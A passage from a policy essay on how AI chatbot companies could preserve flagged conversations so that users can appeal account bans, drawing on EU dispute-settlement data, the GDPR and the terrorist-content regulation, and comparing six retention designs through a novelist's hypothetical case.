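In another 1,950 cases in the later period, the Centre ruled for the platform because it concluded from the platform's reply that Article 21 did not cover the dispute. Platforms have become a little more cooperative on suspensions. The Centre had the content for about 10 of its suspension decisions in May 2026 and for nearly 100 in September. But according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), the Centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content over the year and received two.

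### Why platforms do not send the material

These figures concern social media and do not show that the platforms had deleted anything. Sometimes a platform told the Centre that it could not find the content, although the user had supplied all the details the two sides had agreed were necessary. Sometimes it sent something of little use, such as the user's profile biography. Some platforms also argued that Article 21 did not cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing prohibited content, which the Centre disputes. Hughes told Courthouse News that platforms often blame "operational limitations" (*Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*).

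A YouTube spokesperson cited privacy, saying in AFP's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025) that the Centre had not put in place the safeguards YouTube needed before it could share users' data. The two have since agreed on how to share disputed content, and YouTube has sent some. But Google's two items in a year suggest that the lack of an agreement was not the only obstacle.

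An AI company would have a stronger privacy argument than YouTube, because chats are often far more personal than videos or public comments. The novelist might have mentioned her health or a friend's divorce between questions about her plot. But she would be asking for the review and could agree to let the reviewer see the flagged passage, so it would be odd for the company to use her privacy as a reason to uphold the ban. Secure access and redaction could deal with most of the remaining privacy risk.

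A default decision against the platform is easiest to justify when the platform has the content and won't share it. Without one, a platform could avoid losing by refusing to cooperate. If the platform honestly deleted the content under a published policy, there is no refusal to punish, so the decision needs a different justification, such as that the platform made the accusation and should have to prove it.

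The Centre's limits also exclude some people with the best evidence. It does not accept disputes about hacked accounts, which login records can often settle. Hungary's dispute settlement body has rejected cases in which a suspension followed hacking.

### Whether a default decision restores the account

A user can win a default decision and remain banned. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), which covers its work up to August 2025, says that Meta had implemented about half of the decisions against it in cases where it replied, or around 100 decisions. TikTok had replied in 20 cases and accepted half. These rates exclude decisions that the platforms ignored.

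Later figures are less encouraging. The Centre told Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube about more than 1,000 decisions in cases brought by three civil society groups, mostly about hateful posts that the platforms had left up. The Centre knew of only a handful that the platforms had implemented. It still doesn't receive consistent information about compliance, so it can't say how many banned users got their accounts back after a default decision.

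Data from User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin, suggest that outcomes depend heavily on the platform. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta. These rates include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and fewer than 7% at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that the system is useful, but the low figures for Meta make it look less useful.

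User Rights has the same problem with missing evidence. In disputes about restrictions where it expected the platform to supply the content, it based 66% of its decisions on the fact that information was missing, and nearly all of these favoured the user.

Hughes told the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, in *Przybywa skarg na działania platform, pozasądowy organ ma pomóc*, that a default decision is not a good solution for either side. The user gets a ruling that the platform can dismiss as a technicality, and the platform doesn't learn whether its moderators or classifiers made a mistake. The Centre receives messages every week from users frustrated with the process.

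A platform can avoid this by reconsidering the ban as soon as it sees the user's explanation. About 36% of completed cases at User Rights ended this way, including more than half of those involving one platform and about 2% of those involving another. The dispute body does not need to see the content, so this could suit a company that is reluctant to share private chats. But it works only if the company is willing to change its mind, and a company that has only a score has little reason to do so unless it believes the user.

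### Testing the rules on three bans

The choice of rule matters most when one side caused the loss of evidence or when a mistake could be dangerous. The table shows how each rule would apply to three such bans.

| What happened | If bans always stand | If bans always fall | If fault and stakes matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user deleted the chat | User loses | User wins | Depends on when she deleted it and what the company could have kept |
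| The company let the text expire during an appeal | User loses | User wins | User should normally win |
| The text behind a suspected weapons inquiry is gone | User loses | User wins | Company may keep some restrictions, without treating the violation as proven |

**The user deleted the chat.** Suppose the novelist erased all her chats in the spring to tidy up, and the company banned her in the summer. She had no reason to expect a dispute when she deleted them, so a reviewer should not infer that she was hiding something. But the company should not lift every ban where the user deleted the evidence, because a real poisoner could then clear himself by deleting his chats.

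The fairest result depends on which text is missing. A company can keep its own copy of a flagged passage after the user deletes the chat, as Anthropic appears to do. A company that chose not to should not be able to blame her for its lack of proof. But it had no reason to copy her unflagged plot chats, so she should bear the loss of those. If the flagged question survives and looks alarming, she will need other evidence that she was writing a thriller. Her manuscript might be enough, especially if its murderer uses the toxin she asked about.

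If she deleted the chats after receiving the ban notice, the company could reasonably be more suspicious. The deletion would still be weak evidence against her, since people also delete chats because they are upset or embarrassed. It would be stronger evidence if the notice had identified the conversation and warned her to keep it.

**The company let the text expire.** Suppose a classifier flags the novelist's question on 14 January 2026 and the company warns her. In December 2027, it bans her after a second flag, partly because of the first. She appeals on 20 December and explains that the first flag was a mistake. The company keeps flagged text for two years, so its systems delete the conversation on 14 January 2028. A reviewer opens her appeal six days later and finds only the score.

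This oversight would not help her under the bad-faith test in *Youngblood*. Rule 37(e) might give her some relief in court, but it would allow a presumption in her favour only if the company had meant to destroy the evidence. Both standards are too lenient on the company for an account appeal. The company knew which conversation was in dispute and could easily have kept it, whereas she could only ask it to. The company's carelessness should therefore be enough for her to win on the first flag, and the company should stop counting that flag against her.

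She may still not get her account back. If the second flagged conversation still exists and would justify a ban on its own, the company can rely on it. If the second violation would have led only to a warning, the company should lift the ban. It might occasionally readmit someone who did break the rules twice, but it could still act if that person broke them again.

Suppose a classifier gives a conversation a high risk score for seeking help with a chemical weapon, and the text is later lost through no one's fault. An innocent chemist could lose her work if the ban is wrong, but wrongly reinstating the account could help someone kill many people.

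A simple calculation shows why the company might keep the ban even if it doubts that she broke the rule. Let *p* be the probability that the user did seek such help, and suppose that wrongly reinstating a violator is *C* times as harmful as wrongly banning an innocent user. The ban causes less expected harm if *p* × *C* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means that *p* must be greater than 1 / (1 + *C*):

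| Harm of a wrong reinstatement, compared with a wrong ban | The ban causes less expected harm if the chance of a violation is above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as great | 10% |
| 99 times as great | 1% |

In the earlier example of a very rare violation, only 9% of flags were right. A company that considered a wrong reinstatement 99 times as harmful as a wrong ban would still uphold the ban, even though the user was probably innocent.

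This reasoning can justify too many bans. A company could describe almost any violation as potentially catastrophic, and the chemist can't challenge its estimate of *C*. The calculation should also count only the harm that the ban would prevent. Someone determined to build a weapon might use a competitor's chatbot or open another account. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account after OpenAI banned the first. A company also has more reason to keep the text and ask an expert to read it when the suspected request is more dangerous. If it did neither, it should find it harder to defend the ban later by citing the danger.

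The company also has options between a full ban and full reinstatement. It could restore the chemist's account but block help with hazardous chemistry, or monitor the account for new signs of danger for a limited period. If that seemed too risky, it could refuse access but refund what she had paid and let her export her other work. In either case, it should record that it could not verify the violation. The danger might justify a precaution against her, but it does not make the accusation more likely to be true, so the company should not later use the same score as proof that she tried to build a weapon.

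## What could be kept for an appeal, and for how long

AI companies could keep enough of a conversation for someone to check a ban, so the question of who should lose when there is no evidence would arise less often. But hackers can steal whatever the companies keep, and the police can demand it. EU law already balances these concerns for one narrow kind of content.

### The six-month rule for terrorist content

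An authority in any EU country can order a hosting service to remove terrorist content within an hour. Article 6 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/784 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) then requires the service to preserve that content for six months. The service must also preserve related data that would otherwise be lost with the content, such as the poster's identity and login times.

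The rule exists so that people can challenge a removal and get their content back if they win, and so that the police have material for preventing, investigating and prosecuting terrorist offences. According to the recitals, six months gives people enough time to start a case. If the case is still running after that, the authority or court can ask the company to keep the content for as long as the case requires. The company may use the preserved material only for these two purposes and must store it securely.

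The extension covers cases before an authority or a court, but not complaints to the company itself. The company has two weeks to answer a complaint, so someone who complains on the last day of the six months could get an answer after the company has deleted the content.

The regulation would not help the novelist, because it covers only information that a service disseminates to the public, and nobody else sees her private chats. The duty to preserve also applies only when a company removes content because of an official order, or under measures it must take after an authority has found the company "exposed to terrorist content". A ban under the company's own rules does not trigger that duty. If she had published a custom assistant, the regulation might cover the assistant, but not her chats.

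Preserving content is also of little use if people don't know they can challenge its removal. For *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 62 experts about the regulation and found that nobody had yet challenged a removal order in court. Some users may not have known about the removal, and others may have been put off by having to sue in another country or by expecting their post to be out of date before they won. FRA suggests requiring companies to give users the reasons for a removal without being asked. An AI company that preserved chats for appeals would need to tell banned users that the chats exist and when it will delete them.

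### What the GDPR allows a company to keep

An AI company could adopt a similar rule voluntarily, but it would have to comply with the GDPR's storage limitation principle, which allows personal data to be kept in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed periods, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long should personal data be held* points out. If the purpose is to let the novelist appeal, the company can justify keeping her chats while she can still appeal, but it would need another reason to keep them for seven years.

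In 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU applied this principle to a second copy of customer data. Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, had put subscribers' data in a test database to find and correct errors. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the court accepted that this use was compatible with the original purpose, but held that a company must erase such data once they have served their purpose. By analogy, a separate copy for appeals could be lawful if the company deleted it on time.

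Data minimisation is the principle that personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". The word "adequate" supports keeping enough data for the purpose, although companies usually cite the principle as a reason to keep less. If a company intends to hold a violation against someone for years, keeping only a label and a risk score is arguably inadequate.

The company also needs a lawful basis for keeping the chats. Lewis Silkin's *EDPB guidelines on the DSA-GDPR interplay* (2025) reports that, under the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR, the DSA does not provide one by itself. Under the draft, a company that limits people's data rights in order to preserve evidence must show that this is lawful and necessary, and document it. The board adopted the final version on 17 September 2026, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines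 on the Interplay Between the DSA and the GDPR*.

"Legitimate interests" is probably a safer legal basis for keeping the chats than legal obligation. A company covered by Article 20 of the DSA might argue that it has a legal obligation to keep them because it can't review a complaint diligently without them. But Article 20 does not expressly require preservation, and Lewis Silkin describes the legal obligation basis as covering only what is strictly necessary for express duties. To rely on legitimate interests, the company would have to weigh its reasons for keeping the chats against the user's interests and record the result, which should not be difficult for a short hold that mainly benefits the user.

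Sensitive data need a further justification. The GDPR allows companies to process health data, for example, when this is necessary for a legal claim. That exception applies more clearly to a user who has announced a claim than to millions of banned users who may never make one. A company could ask for explicit consent in the ban notice, but the novelist can't consent for a friend whose illness she has described to the chatbot. Redaction and strict limits on access would reduce the harm to the friend, but not eliminate it.

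The EU may relax some of these rules. Critics cited in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* say the Council's October 2026 position would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest in processing personal data with AI. That could make it easier for a company to establish a lawful basis, but it would still have to justify how long it kept each chat, because storage limitation is a separate principle.

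A law requiring AI companies to keep everyone's conversations in case of a ban would be much harder to defend than one limited to accounts that a company has warned or banned. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), the Court of Justice has allowed laws requiring the general retention of traffic and location data, such as records of who called whom, only to protect national security. Conversations reveal more than such records do.

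### Six designs

A company could choose one of these designs or combine several:

| Design | Mistakes it could help correct | Privacy cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence excerpt:** the company saves a short passage | Obvious misreadings | Usually low | The passage leaves out the innocent explanation |
| **Sealed conversation:** the company locks away the full text until there is an appeal | Misreadings, misapplied rules and missing context within that chat | High | Someone leaks it or opens it for another reason |
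| **Written rationale:** the company records why it acted, with the classifier and policy versions | Use of the wrong rule or threshold, known software faults | Low, but it preserves an accusation | Nobody can compare it with the text |
| **User-held copy:** the user keeps the text and the company keeps a code for verifying it | The same as a sealed conversation | Low | The user has no copy, or submits only the chats that help her |
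| **Preservation hold:** the ban notice stops the deletion of other chats | Missing context from those chats | High | It starts after the chats have gone |
| **Joint expiry:** the company deletes the score along with the text | None, but old mistakes stop counting | None, since the company keeps less | Repeat violators start afresh, or the company keeps text for longer |

### What three records show about one scene

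Suppose the classifier flags a violent scene from the novelist's thriller instead of her question about toxins. On 14 January 2026, she pastes in a passage in which Edmund, the murderer, describes the killing himself. The classifier gives it 0.93 for violence, and the company saves three sentences as an evidence excerpt:

> I put it in his coffee while my sister was at church. When he tried to stand, I held him down until he stopped kicking. Nobody will ask, because nobody liked him.

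A reviewer who sees only this excerpt could reasonably mistake it for a confession. But if the company shows it to the novelist, she will recognise it and can send the chapter that contains it. Someone could write a fake chapter to explain away a real confession, but a full manuscript with a consistent plot would be hard to produce for an appeal.

The ten surrounding turns, five of her messages and five replies, would be enough to clear her without her help. Before pasting the scene, she had asked the chatbot to make her narrator sound colder. Afterwards, the chatbot suggested cutting the line about church, and she refused because the sister finds the cup two chapters later. But she also said she had based the victim on her ex-husband, whom she named, and described his heart condition. A reviewer who read these turns would therefore see his health data too, and a nervous one might find the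 remark alarming.

A written rationale might look like this:

> The message is a first-person account of poisoning and restraining a man, with no sign of fiction. It breaches section 2 of the usage policy, version of 1 December 2025. Classifier version 14 assessed one message and gave it a score of 0.93, above the threshold of 0.90.

The last entry in the rationale records that the classifier assessed her message in isolation, which explains the mistake. Neither the excerpt nor the ten turns would reveal this. Although the rationale does not show that Edmund is a character, the reviewer could then discount "no sign of fiction", and the company could check whether the same setting had led to other wrongful bans.

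### Why the classifier should not choose the excerpt

A company might let its classifier choose the excerpt, since software can do this instantly for millions of flags. But if the classifier picks the sentences that raise the risk score most, it will tend to leave out the ones that best support an innocent explanation. For example, it would include the sentence about holding the man down, which raises the score a lot, and omit the request to make the narrator sound colder, which lowers the score because it suggests fiction.

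Asking a language model to quote its evidence would create a similar bias, because the instruction is to find signs of a violation. A classifier that processes one message at a time also can't quote an explanation from another message.

A fixed rule would be fairer. The company could always save the five turns before the flagged message and the five after it, whatever they contain. It could also have a second model look for passages that suggest an innocent purpose, and let the user add her own while the chats still exist. If the user is a novelist who outlined her plot three weeks earlier in another chat, the fixed rule would miss the outline. Searching her whole account might find it, but the company would then process many private chats that nobody had flagged.

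### Sealing the full conversation

Keeping a sealed copy of the whole conversation avoids having to choose an excerpt. When a classifier flags a conversation, the company encrypts the full text and stores it separately from the data it uses for training and everyday moderation. If the user appeals, two employees must approve opening the copy. A reviewer then reads it, and the system logs the access. The company deletes the copy when the appeal period or the dispute ends.

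Anthropic already uses some of these controls for organisations that previously had zero data retention and want to use its most capable models. It keeps their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, and by default none of its staff can read them. A small set of approved reviewers can get access in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Eligible organisations can also manage their own encryption keys and get audit logs of access.

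These controls exist to detect misuse, and Anthropic does not describe them as applying to personal accounts. But they suggest that restricted, logged access is practical for a large AI company. To adapt them for appeals, the company would need to allow the sealed copy to be opened when a user appeals, and tell the user who had read it. A log would also help establish whether a reviewer opened the conversation before upholding a ban, although it can't show how carefully they read it.

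The separation also has to work in practice. In a case about HADOPI, the French anti-piracy agency, the Court of Justice required internet providers to keep retained data under "watertight separation". EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* considers it unlikely that providers' current practices meet the court's detailed requirements. An AI company could have similar difficulty, because its safety researchers would have good reasons to study flagged chats. Outside auditors should therefore be able to check the logs.

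It is also unclear how a company should share a sealed conversation with an independent reviewer. DOT Europe, an industry group, complained that the board's draft guidelines did not address sharing data with dispute settlement bodies. The simplest solution may be to let the reviewer read the text on the company's system, with the user's permission and without taking a copy.

### Letting the user keep the text

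The company could give the text to the user instead of storing it. This design relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a text. The same text always produces the same code, and changing even one comma changes the code.

When the classifier flags the scene, the company computes the code, tells the novelist about the flag and offers her a download of the conversation. It can then delete the text and keep only the code. If she appeals two years later, she uploads her copy and the company recomputes the code. If the codes match, the reviewer can be practically certain that she has not altered the conversation.

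A record can match its code and still be incomplete. A real poisoner might describe the killing as fiction in one chat and ask where to buy the toxin in another. If he submits only the first, the code will match, but the record will mislead the reviewer. The company can also cause this problem by computing a code for only the three flagged sentences. A match would then verify those sentences without showing that Edmund is a character.

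The company could reduce this risk by keeping a numbered list of codes for all the chats in an account. A reviewer could then see that chats 12 and 13 were missing, but not what they contained or why the user had deleted them.

There are also some practical difficulties:

- The export must preserve the text exactly. If a later version of the download tool changes the line breaks, an honest copy will fail the test.
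- Someone with access to the codes could guess a very short message and check whether its code matches. Adding a long random value to the text before computing the code prevents this, as long as the company stores that value only in the user's copy.
- The company would still have to protect the codes and set a retention period for them. Under the European Data Protection Board's July 2026 draft on anonymisation, information can be personal data for an organisation that can link it to someone but anonymous for others, as Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* explains. An AI company can link each code to an account.

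The main weakness of user-held copies is that users have to save them. A careful business customer might do this automatically, but someone who gets a warning on her phone probably won't. These copies therefore work better as a backup than as the only record.

### Stopping deletion when the ban begins

A preservation hold protects the chats that no classifier flagged. When the company sends the ban notice, it stops erasing these chats, including any the user recently deleted. In the notice, the company tells her about the hold and lets her end it, shorten it, or extend it until the appeal is over. A restriction request can do much the same, but only if the user knows to send one in time.

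In the earlier example, the company banned the novelist five days before her deleted plot chats were due to be erased. An automatic hold would save them even if she learned about her data rights only weeks later.

Holding chats for appeals would substantially reduce privacy, because most banned users never appeal. If Anthropic had placed a six-month hold on every account it banned in the first half of 2026, it would have kept chats from about 29 accounts for each appeal it received. Anthropic could exclude from the hold any bans unrelated to chats, such as those for using Claude from an unsupported country. It could also shorten the automatic hold. At the same rate of bans, a 30-day hold would cover about 1.9 million accounts at a time.

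As a compromise, the company could keep saved chats until the appeal period ends, which adds little risk because it was already storing them. It could keep deleted chats for only 30 days unless the user asks for longer. This would respect the user's decision to delete them while leaving time to reconsider.

### Letting the score expire with the text

Under joint expiry, the company deletes a risk score on the same day it deletes the last text that could support it. This can't correct a mistaken ban, but it stops an old scoring mistake from contributing to another one.

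The Court of Justice similarly held that a credit agency should not keep information about a person's discharge from bankruptcy for longer than German law allowed public registers to keep it, JD Supra reports. The agency also had to erase unlawfully processed data as soon as possible. An AI company's risk score does not come from a public register, so the ruling does not directly apply. But the court objected to a private company using damaging information after its official source was no longer public.

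A provider would object that deleting the score and the conversations at the same time helps people who break the rules every few years. It could still keep a bare record of the ban to recognise their new accounts. It would lose only the ability to count an old score that no one can check as a first offence when they break the rules again. That loss seems reasonable for minor violations, but it is harder to accept for someone who once asked for help with a chemical weapon. In such cases, the company could keep both the score and the conversations for longer.

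A company could undermine this design in two ways. It could keep all flagged text for seven years so that it could keep the scores for as long, so the text needs its own maximum period. It could also delete the score but keep its effects. If the 2026 flag made detection more sensitive on the novelist's account, that setting should expire with the score, because it would otherwise keep making another flag more likely.

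### Material the company cannot keep or return

Some material does not fit any of these designs. Possessing or sharing child sexual abuse images is a crime in most countries, so a company can't send a user copies of them for her appeal. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material and keep the reported material for a year, but that does not entitle the user to get it back.

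The match itself may be wrong, as it was when Discord banned people over images of chessboards. The company can't know that an image is harmless until someone looks at it, so deleting it immediately could make the mistake permanent. Where the law allows, a small team of trained reviewers should check the image before the company deletes it. The user could receive the date, the file name and a written description, which would be enough to recognise their own picture of a chessboard.

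Dangerous instructions are easier to deal with. If a chatbot has explained how to make a nerve agent, the company can restrict access to the reply and return only the user's own messages. The reviewer would still need the full text to judge what the user was trying to do. For stolen passwords or other people's medical records, redaction will usually be enough.

An investigation may also prevent the company from telling a user what it has preserved. Under the European Union's rules on terrorist content, an authority can forbid disclosure for six weeks, then for another six. An AI company that receives a similar order should start the appeal period only when it can notify the user, so that she does not lose half of her time to appeal.

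### Breaches and demands from authorities

An archive of flagged conversations would be an attractive target for hackers because it would connect real people with their most alarming or embarrassing messages, each labelled with an accusation. Someone who stole Edmund's three sentences and the label "violence" could try to blackmail the novelist, even though the scene is fiction.

The Digi case shows the danger of keeping extra copies. It arose from a data breach in one of the company's databases, according to Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies the interpretation of purpose and storage limitation principles*. Encrypting the copies and storing the keys separately would limit the damage from a breach, but only timely deletion removes the risk. Regulators may also start to learn of breaches later. Companies now generally have 72 hours to report one, but the Council of the EU wants to extend this to 96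 hours and require a report only if the breach is likely to create a high risk to people.

A company that keeps conversations for appeals will also receive demands for them, and it can't refuse a valid court order just because it kept the text for another purpose. A user may therefore find it hard to decide whether to have her chats kept if they show no violation but reveal something else, such as drug use. Before she agrees to a longer hold, the ban notice should warn her that a court could order the company to hand them over.

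The company could let a banned user hold the only encryption key to her preserved conversations, so that it could not open them without her. This would protect her from many demands for those conversations, but it would also let a dangerous user withhold evidence of a planned attack. For serious threats, the company will reasonably insist on keeping a key. It could still publish how many demands it receives for preserved conversations. The European Union already requires its member states to collect such figures for preserved terrorist content.

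### A sample schedule

The following schedule is only an illustration, and no law discussed here requires it. It assumes that the classifier flagged the violent scene on 14 January 2026, that the company banned the novelist and notified her on 16 January, and that she had six months to appeal.

| Record | Deletion if she does not appeal | Deletion if she appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed copy of the flagged conversation | 30 July 2026 | Three months after the company's final answer, or when any outside case ends if that is later |
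| Chats she had recently deleted | 15 February 2026, or 30 July if she asks | The same as the sealed copy, if she asks |
| Ten surrounding turns, rationale, verification code and score | 14 January 2028, all on the same day | When the sealed copy goes if she wins; otherwise 14 January 2028 or the end of any outside case, whichever is later |
| Log of who opened the sealed copy | 14 January 2028 | The same, or the end of any outside case if that is later |
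| Record of the ban, without the score | When the ban ends | When the company lifts the ban |

The table leaves out her saved chats because the company would keep them until at least 30 July unless she deleted them herself. The appeal period ends on 16 July and the first deletion is on 30 July, which gives the company two weeks to register a last-minute appeal. The three months after the company's final answer give her time to go to a dispute settlement body or a court.

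After July, the company would have only ten turns of the conversation. A reviewer would ideally want more, but the user would already have had six months to challenge the flag while the full text was available. The company should remove her ex-husband's name and illness from those turns, since neither is needed to show that Edmund is a character.

A warning should start the same schedule as a ban. If the novelist received only a warning in January 2026, she could contest it while the company still had the scene. If she did nothing, the company would delete the score in January 2028, and if it wanted to ban her after a second flag in 2030, it would have to justify the ban on that flag alone.
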